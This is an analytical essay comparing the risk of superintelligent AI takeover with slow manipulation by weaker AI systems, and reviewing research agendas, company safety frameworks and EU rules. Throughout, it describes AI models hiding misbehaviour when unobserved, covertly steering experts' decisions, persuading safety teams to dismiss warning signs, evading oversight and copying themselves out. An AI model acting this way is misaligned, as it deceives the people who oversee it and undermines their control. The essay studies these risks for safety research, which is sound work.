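People usually answer the objection that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events by pointing out that many paths lead to the same end. For example, an AI that fails to win over a company's leaders could try any of many legislators. This answer is sound if the paths don't all depend on the same condition. Suppose a weaker system has three plans that all require a slow takeoff, which has a 40% chance. In a slow takeoff, each plan independently has a 20% chance of working. At least one would then work about 49% of the time, so the overall chance is about 20%. Ten such plans would raise it to about 36%, but no number of plans could raise it above 40%.

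A superintelligence would also have many possible methods, but the time limit that rules out most of the weaker system's plans would not apply to it. This is the best reason to consider the superintelligence route more likely, stronger than the number of steps. The argument depends on a fast takeoff, and Davidson's doubts about computing power show how uncertain that still is.

### What should change a reader's mind

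Owen and Bye plan to repeat Epoch AI's test, which would be especially informative. If a model invented a training method as good as an unfamiliar human one and reported its results accurately, AI would be closer to doing research without people. That would be a reason to expect superintelligence sooner and to give less weight to slow political plans. The same conclusions would follow if research kept accelerating without faster growth in computing power, or if METR's estimate stayed near two when it included other companies' models.

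A long plateau in AI research would favor the manipulation route, especially if AI became more deeply involved in decisions during that time. Barnes proposed a useful test of that involvement, which is to give people an assistant tailored to them and see whether about half come to trust it more than their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it choose much of the news they see. Rapid adoption of AI in sales, diplomacy and political consulting would also suggest that its ability to persuade was catching up with its ability to write software.

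Some evidence may count against both routes. Tadepalli distinguishes tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing code that passes a test, from fuzzy tasks, where even experts struggle to measure success. Real-world persuasion is fuzzy, and so is deciding which research idea deserves a month of work. AI's failure to transform elections might mean that its skill on tasks that are easy to check carries over poorly to fuzzy ones. In that case, both superintelligence and dangerous persuasion could be further away than the research figures suggest.

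## What research does each route call for?

Researchers worried about a superintelligent takeover need methods that will work on a system nobody has built. Those who worry more about manipulation by weaker systems can start by studying the models people already use, but they have to find out how those models influence people over years and when people have a lot to lose.

### Giving a system the right goals

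A developer can't look up a model's goals in its code, because engineers only write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody decides what those numbers represent, and MIRI describes such systems as grown, not designed. Many different goals could lead to the same high scores, so the scores don't show which goal a model has.

MIRI separates two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be good if a very capable system pursued it as far as possible. Inner alignment means getting the system to have that goal. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because developers can't yet reliably instil any goal. It compares training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Similarly, a goal that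 matches the developers' intentions during training could stop matching them once the system has new options.

One kind of research therefore studies how training shapes goals. Researchers can train copies of a model that differ in only one respect, such as whether developers penalised cheating, and compare how they behave when they have reason to think nobody is watching. This would help answer Christiano's question of whether penalties teach a model to stop misbehaving or to hide its misbehaviour. The method becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

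Reading goals directly from a model's internals could avoid that weakness. This is one aim of interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Researchers can test a method by having one team train a model to pursue a secret goal and another team try to discover it. They have made real but limited progress, and in 2024 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, warned against concluding from this progress that researchers had the problem under control.

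MIRI doubts that even good tools would be enough. A model has no separate part for bad behavior, because the planning that gets it around obstacles in a coding project would also help it get around people. And if developers discard every model whose thoughts look dangerous, they may select for models whose dangerous thoughts are harder to recognize. This is a reason to keep some tools out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

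Good goals also have to persist through a large increase in a system's ability. In May 2024, Anthropic altered Claude's internals so that it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. MIRI notes that the model sometimes noticed the contradictions in its replies and tried to work around them. A more capable system might similarly work around a change meant to keep it safe.

Researchers can study smaller jumps in ability now. They could train a model to be honest, train it further in science or programming, and see whether it stays honest. If honesty declined more after larger jumps, they could estimate how much ability a model can gain before current methods fail to keep it honest. Mythos 5's training may not have carried over even from short questions to long tasks.

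### Why there may be no second try

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI argues that this won't work for superintelligence, because many of the problems don't appear until a system is capable enough for a failure to be fatal. Developers would have to solve them on what MIRI calls the first critical try.

Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment method has a 70% chance of working, and so does each corrected version. If developers notice every failure and can try again, they have about a 97% chance of succeeding within three attempts. If the first failure ends human control, their chance stays at 70%.

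Tests can't completely solve this problem, because researchers can't safely offer a system a real opportunity to take over, only a fake one. MIRI compares such tests to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game while the candidate knows you are watching. You would learn very little about what the candidate would do in office.

For these reasons, MIRI concludes that only a halt is likely to be enough. It thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and many other people have an interest in promoting their own ideas. In July 2023, OpenAI started a team to align superintelligence, admitting that its current methods would not scale to such systems. It disbanded the team ten months later.

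A halt would have to be worldwide, because less cautious developers could continue after a careful one stopped. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI. Governments would track the relevant chips, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. Alignment research would still be useful during a halt, because someone would have to establish when it was safe to resume.

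A commenter on MIRI's essay gives a strong reply, arguing that AI systems about as good as humans at most work might exist for several years before any are vastly better. During that time, researchers could study when those systems become misaligned, test fixes, and have the systems do alignment research while limiting the damage they could do. The commenter still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. A defender of the essay answers that this period might be too short and hectic to save anyone, and asks whether three years of it would change the conclusion.

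A three-year takeoff would allow many rounds of experiments, while one lasting a few months might allow only one or two. But the systems available in those years could not win a conflict with humanity, so the last step would still be untested.

### Measuring slow influence

With weaker systems, researchers can measure the danger itself, though most of their current methods capture only part of it. Gausen, who studies AI influence for the UK government, lists five methods, from the simplest to the most demanding:

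- Checking whether a model refuses to manipulate people.
- Having it talk with a simulated user over many turns.
- Asking experts to provoke bad behavior.
- Analysing logs of real conversations.
- Running randomised trials with people.

Refusal tests and simulated users are the most common ways to study manipulation by AI models because they are cheap enough to repeat for every new model. They show what a model tries to do, but not whether it would succeed in influencing real people. Gausen points out that influence also depends on who the user is, how long they have used the system and what they use it for.

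Persuasion over long periods is especially hard to study. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect because each session may look harmless by itself. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks. Participants in such trials often drop out, and those who remain know that researchers are reading their conversations. If 5% left each month, 54% would remain after a year and 29% after two.

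Even a long trial may involve little persuasion. In the experiment on covert arguments about basic income, the chatbot argued its side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person over eight weeks. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey but never ran it, so they can't say whether the small effect lasted.

Other studies differ on how long AI influence lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that people's moral judgements were still different after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. In the much larger experiments against champion debaters, most of the AI's effect disappeared within 5 to 10 months.

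AI companies could run longer studies without recruiting anyone. A company introducing a memory feature, for example, could give it to a random half of its users first. A year later, it could check whether those users followed the assistant's advice more often than the other half, including when the advice was bad. Outside researchers would need access to the results, because the company might not want to publish them.

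Researchers also need to measure what people will do when it requires some sacrifice. The petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues used required very little of people. A more relevant test could resemble the fake phishing emails that many companies send to their staff. An AI assistant could ask an employee for access it didn't need, in a system where granting it would have no effect. Staff could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when one would happen.

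### Honesty when nobody can check the answer

Philosophy is not the only subject in which raters can't check a model's answers and may end up rewarding whatever convinces them.

One possible remedy is to train models on questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters don't. A rater discusses a question with the model before answering it, and the model is rewarded only if the rater's answer is right, so it gains nothing by persuading the rater of a wrong one. Researchers can also have two models argue opposite sides, so that each has a reason to expose the other's misleading claims.

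These methods need to work on questions that nobody can check, which are also the ones where a leader would depend most on an adviser. Researchers could get some evidence by training a model this way in chemistry and then testing it on legal questions that the raters can't answer but experts can. If the model still left raters better informed, it would probably have learned something more general than how to get rewards in chemistry.

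### Second opinions

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports on a trial which suggests that, contrary to the usual assumption, experts who use AI agents often don't make the decisions that matter. An official who treats AI advice as only one input might therefore still be manipulated.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave an AI coding agent and data about a fictional farming cooperative to 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. The specialists had to recommend whether to extend an advisory service to every farm or end it. This involved four technical decisions with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

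The specialists did not know about the coin flips, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four technical preferences predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a random preference about the recommendation itself, but that moved the result by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An agent can therefore influence a decision without saying much about it, so someone who checks only what the agent says about the decision might miss the manipulation.

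The specialists had little reason to resist, since both options were always reasonable. The trial doesn't show that they would have followed bad advice. They also benefited from the AI. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Telling officials to stop using AI would be unpopular and might lead to worse decisions.

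According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to change it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. But a written record of the user's original view would at least let someone else see what had changed.

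A second AI adviser would help most if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, both are wrong 10% of the time, and if half of each adviser's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong about 5% of the time. Researchers could estimate how often different companies' models make the same mistakes by giving them the same difficult decisions. The second adviser should also start from the original data, because reviewing only the first adviser's recommendation would leave its earlier choices unchecked.

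### Disclosure and vulnerable people

People might resist manipulation better if they knew when they were dealing with AI. Disclosure would have exposed the fake accounts that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, and the Reddit account that posed as a trauma counsellor. But in some experiments, people who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Researchers should test whether labelling a message as AI-generated reduces its influence or only tells people its source.

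A label can also get lost when a person passes the advice on. In the farming trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A legislator who reads a staff memo would need to know which judgements in it began with an AI, and the staff member may not remember.

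Studies of vulnerability can show where to concentrate protection. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to resolve a conflict. In the farming trial, neither experience, education nor distrust of AI reliably protected anyone. Institutions may differ in vulnerability more than individuals do. Researchers could map which decisions in a government or an AI company depend on a single model, and which employees could give it more access or stop others from switching it off.

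### When people can correct mistakes

People may be able to try again after a failure in this area. Once AISI had stopped its agents, other researchers could study why the agents had misbehaved. A weaker system that fails to win over an official has probably produced evidence against itself.

Manipulation is harder to correct if it affects the people responsible for correcting it. A model could persuade a safety team that a warning sign was a measurement error, and the team might then defend that conclusion as its own. In the earlier illustration, three attempts gave a 97% chance of success if developers noticed every failure. If they noticed only half the failures and stopped trying after missing one, the chance would fall to about 82%. Research on keeping these people independent of the model's influence is especially valuable because every other correction depends on them.

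### Where would more effort help most?

A smaller risk can be the better one to work on if the same effort removes a large enough share of it. Suppose superintelligent takeover has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and manipulation by weaker systems has a 1% chance, a ratio similar to the one Barnes guessed for persuasion. Work that removes 2% of the takeover risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The same amount of work would have to remove 20% of the manipulation risk to do as much good.

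This could happen if the smaller risk is neglected, since the first researchers in a field can usually take the easiest and most useful projects. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers working on either risk removes 5% of that risk. The table shows what ten more researchers would achieve.

| Risk | People already working on it | Reduction from ten more people |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent takeover (10%) | 1,000 | 0.007 percentage points |
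| Manipulation (1%) | 200 | 0.004 percentage points |
| Manipulation (1%) | 20 | 0.029 percentage points |

If 200 people already study manipulation, the new researchers would do more good working on superintelligence. If only 20 do, the new researchers would do about four times as much good working on manipulation. Under these assumptions, the two choices would be about equally good when the smaller field has a tenth as many people as the larger one.

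Tractability could also reverse the ranking. If alignment is so hard that each doubling of the workforce removes only 1% of the larger risk, ten more people would reduce that risk by about 0.001 points, and manipulation would be the better choice even with 200 people already working on it. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment research might reasonably prefer to work on manipulation or on halting AI development.

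There is some evidence that research on AI manipulation is neglected. Gausen calls human influence somewhat under-researched in AI safety, and Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider the manipulation of a developer's staff by its own model a neglected threat, and offer a framework for arguing that a model will not do this. But short conversations are no longer neglected, largely because of AISI's work. Research is still lacking mainly on long relationships, actions that require sacrifice, and people in power.

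The time available also affects what is worth doing. A five-year study of AI advisers would finish too late if superintelligence arrived in two years. Linch still wants much more work on AI manipulation, but leans towards prioritizing a pause after METR's report on faster AI research.

### Work that helps with both

Training models to be honest would help with both dangers. MIRI argues that human feedback fails when people can't fully understand what a system proposes. A minister with a clever AI adviser faces this problem as much as an engineer with a superintelligent one. A method that kept models honest on questions beyond their raters' knowledge would be useful long before superintelligence, and researchers could learn from its failures what to fix.

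Detecting deception would also help with both routes, especially if researchers could compare what a model says with what its internals indicate it believes. However, a lie detector would miss some of the most effective manipulation. Linch counts selectively presented facts as persuasion, and even experiments chosen because their honest results will support the desired conclusion. A model may also have reasoned its way into a convenient belief, as Mythos 5 seems to have done about the maintainer, so that its words match its beliefs. Researchers therefore also need to examine what a system leaves out and how it reached its beliefs.

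The two fields already share some techniques. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which researchers directly adjusted models' internals to control how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user. This let the researchers measure how people responded to a precise change in the model.

Research on manipulation could also protect research on superintelligence. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that AI preferences could determine important decisions in AI safety research. If ten safety teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than they think.

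### Where the two agendas conflict

The simplest conflict is over money, because a grant can be spent only once. Paying 3,000 trial participants $20 a month for two years would cost $1.44 million in payments alone, which could otherwise support interpretability research. Competition for talent is a smaller problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that psychologists, behavioral scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction have led the long-term studies so far, and few of them would otherwise be studying the internals of language models. Funders could also start with projects that serve both agendas.

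Researchers disagree about whether they can learn anything about later models by testing current ones. MIRI thinks success on weak systems is little evidence of success on a system that could take over. Others reply that human-level systems will be closer to superintelligence than today's chatbots are, so researchers can check whether their results hold at each stage. Studies of manipulation have another advantage because they also measure people, who change much more slowly than AI. If busy officials rarely check technical assumptions today, they probably won't check them in five years either. But a more capable system may find weaknesses that no current model can exploit, so these studies are better at finding vulnerabilities than at proving that people are safe.

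The remaining conflict is about what to tell governments. Steckler, the former company commander who doubts that AI could defeat the world's militaries, thinks dramatic takeover stories could make misalignment harder to address, because policymakers and security professionals are likely to dismiss them. He would focus on poorly controlled AI, especially in military use, which he considers a large and present danger. Many of the solutions to that problem would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and officials would accept them more readily. According to *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published by Brookings, policymakers do tend to dismiss existential risks.

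*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, argues against giving risks low priority because they are classed as "speculative", and against waiting until a risk is immediate to prepare for it. The essay replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the objection also applies to Steckler's advice. If takeoff is fast, a danger could go from speculative to uncontrollable before a government could respond.

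Steckler's strategy works best where the same measure helps with both kinds of danger. Officials can support secure testing, monitoring of agents and independent advice without believing in superintelligence. But wanting better control of military drones gives nobody a reason to stop training larger models, so advocates of a worldwide halt would eventually have to explain what they fear. MIRI tries to connect the two concerns by pointing out that its off switch would also help with smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic.

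Steckler's claim that takeover stories drive policymakers away is also testable. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to a briefing about a takeover scenario, a real incident such as AISI's, or both. Several months later, they could check which staff had asked for more information or proposed a safeguard. If fewer had done so after the combined briefing than after the briefing on the incident alone, that would be good evidence for Steckler's claim.

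## What do AI companies and regulators guard against?

The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond if a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research, since that could lead quickly to superintelligence. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and it concerns people who misuse a model, so it doesn't directly cover a model that manipulates people for its own ends. The European Union's rules name both manipulation and loss of control.

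### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls this threshold a critical capability level, a level at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company describes this level as exploratory and may change it substantially.

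Before releasing a model that has reached the level, Google DeepMind must add safeguards, such as monitoring conversations and closing abusive accounts. It must also write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get internal approval. The company recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. This reasoning is sound for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but weaker for a trusted adviser, because people can't organise a defence if they haven't noticed the adviser's influence.

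These safeguards apply only to models released outside Google DeepMind, but a company's own executives and safety staff would be among the most useful people for a misaligned system to influence. A separate threshold partly fills this gap. The company has to assess the risk periodically, including from internal use, once a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

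To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) records participants' views and randomly assigns them to a model or to a comparison group without AI. Only some of the models have explicit instructions to manipulate. Researchers then measure the participants' views again and observe their behavior. They record how often the model attempts manipulation and how well it works.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. It solved only one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 tests of whether it understood its situation. These results are a year old, so they are weak evidence about later models.

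These results are consistent with FAR.AI's test, in which Gemini 3 Pro was willing to argue for harmful acts. The threshold depends on what a model can achieve, so a model could stay below it even if it would try to talk people into nearly anything.

For automated AI research, the framework has one level for AI that substantially speeds up progress and another for AI that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities. At both levels it calls for stronger security, but it doesn't require the company to stop training more capable models, because the test of acceptable risk applies to releases and high-risk internal use, not to further development. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement, but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

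### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). When it announced the change, it said it would instead handle persuasion through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

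OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk may explain why it removed the persuasion category from its framework. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow changes in public opinion are not immediate, so they would have trouble meeting the last condition until it was too late to reverse them. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The removal also seems inconsistent with Sam Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion will come early. OpenAI does not appear to have restored the category since.

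OpenAI's other measures help against people who misuse its models, but a ban on campaigning doesn't restrain a model that tries to influence people without being asked. The Model Spec addresses the model's own behavior, though a model can fail to follow it. OpenAI has no persuasion threshold, so no result on a persuasion test automatically requires it to add safeguards before release.

OpenAI's framework is stricter on self-improvement than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's highest level covers AI that can do research without people, or that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

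### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds, none of which is for manipulation. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The policy does mention manipulation as something misaligned AI might do. Anthropic worries that models used at AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their safety, and that governments might later face similar risks.

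Google DeepMind's threshold would cover a propagandist using a very persuasive model, and Anthropic's high-stakes threshold comes closer to covering a misaligned AI adviser, but neither covers both cases.

Crossing the high-stakes threshold commits Anthropic to fairly little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company will describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry also make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, but it won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

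Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts such an argument. It considers severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment very unlikely, but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that existing safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed, so the argument depends heavily on the first judgement. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Anthropic's policy warns that very capable AI might manipulate evidence about its own safety.

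The automated research threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

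It has become hard to tell when a company crosses this kind of line. In February, Anthropic (2026) said its assessments under an earlier version of the threshold were more subjective than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company then changed its account in documents for investors. In October, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

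The response under the policy is more security research, detailed logging of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review. A pause isn't automatic, though Anthropic separately promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead over competitors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

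Pausing a new model's release protects people from its influence, but a company can still use unreleased models to speed up its research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### The European Union

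Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

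The EU AI Act bans companies from selling or using AI systems that manipulate people into decisions likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a small company's chatbot as well as the most powerful models. It applies whether manipulation is a system's aim or only its effect, although the word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about models that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it. An AI adviser that slanted five answers in 1,000 might be very hard to catch, because someone would have to show that the slant changed a decision and was likely to cause significant harm.

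The Act has further rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply.

The code requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Its description of manipulation mentions influence over several turns of conversation. It also mentions both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so it covers the public movement as well as the trusted adviser. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

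For each risk, a signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. If the model exceeds that limit, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release. METR (2025) hosts a framework text that covers the same four risks and includes a method for deciding when each becomes unacceptable. Companies largely set their own limits, which is the weakness of this approach.

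Incident reporting also suits sudden failures better than slow ones. Under the code, a provider has five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or an infringement of fundamental rights. Unlike a model's escape, a gradual change in what millions of people believe may never produce an incident that someone can date and report.

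The US government has relied more on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

| Body | Rule on manipulation | Rule on loss of control | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards and a safety case before outside release | Risk assessments for stealthy models, and stronger security as AI speeds up research | A model reaches a capability level |
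| OpenAI | No threshold, but usage restrictions and misuse investigations | Safeguards for self-improving AI, and a halt at the highest level until adequate ones exist | A model reaches a capability level, or someone breaks the usage rules |
| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Reports on misalignment, then more security, logging and outside review | Companies rely heavily on a model capable of sabotage, or research reaches double the normal pace |
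| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on selling or using the system | None in this article | Manipulation causes significant harm or is likely to |
| EU code of practice | Test, reduce the risk, report and monitor | The same | A model has systemic risk, or a serious incident occurs |

### Can a threshold catch slow influence?

Thresholds for a single model could catch a sudden jump in persuasive ability, but they would probably miss small effects that add up over millions of conversations. If a chatbot used by 100 million voters moved 1% of them to the same side, it would move a million people, enough to decide a close election. In a simple experiment, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51%. With 2,000 people in each group, they would probably miss any shift smaller than about three percentage points.

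The eight-week experiment on basic income found a covert effect of about this size, but could not distinguish it from zero. Small effects are therefore a reason to run larger studies. They might add up, but they might also fade between conversations or cancel out if different chatbots pushed in different directions.

Google DeepMind's definition could cover slow influence, since it refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model". But under the framework, the size of a release is explicitly a factor only in judging safeguards for a model that has already reached a threshold, and a model below every threshold is acceptable to release. A model's test score is the same whether it has 1,000 users or 100 million, so assessors would have to account for the number of users when they estimate how much harm it could do.

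The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but that manipulation with AI was not yet widespread in the real world. In later experiments, AI beat expert persuaders, so the first finding is now more out of date than the second. The report recommends using several layers of safeguards in general, because each can fail. Monitoring after release is the most important layer against slow influence, since a test before release can't show how a model will affect its users over a year.

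Companies could set limits on a model's total influence as well as its ability. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude shows that a company can estimate how often its model risks distorting users' beliefs. If that rate stayed the same while conversations grew tenfold, risky conversations would also grow tenfold, and a limit on their total number could trigger action even though the model had not changed. Companies could also test whether successive versions favor the same side on important questions.

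No company can see the combined influence of all its competitors' models, so a regulator would have to measure it. The EU's AI Office is well placed because it already receives risk reports from many providers. It could ask them to measure influence in the same way, then add up the results. The AI Act's preamble offers some support for this approach, since it mentions that harm from manipulation can accumulate over time.

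Anthropic's automated research threshold is a precedent for a rule that covers more than one model. The threshold depends partly on how fast the company's AI is improving overall, so in November the company declared it met while saying that its newest model did not meet it. A similar rule for manipulation could depend on how much a company's models together change what their users believe and do.
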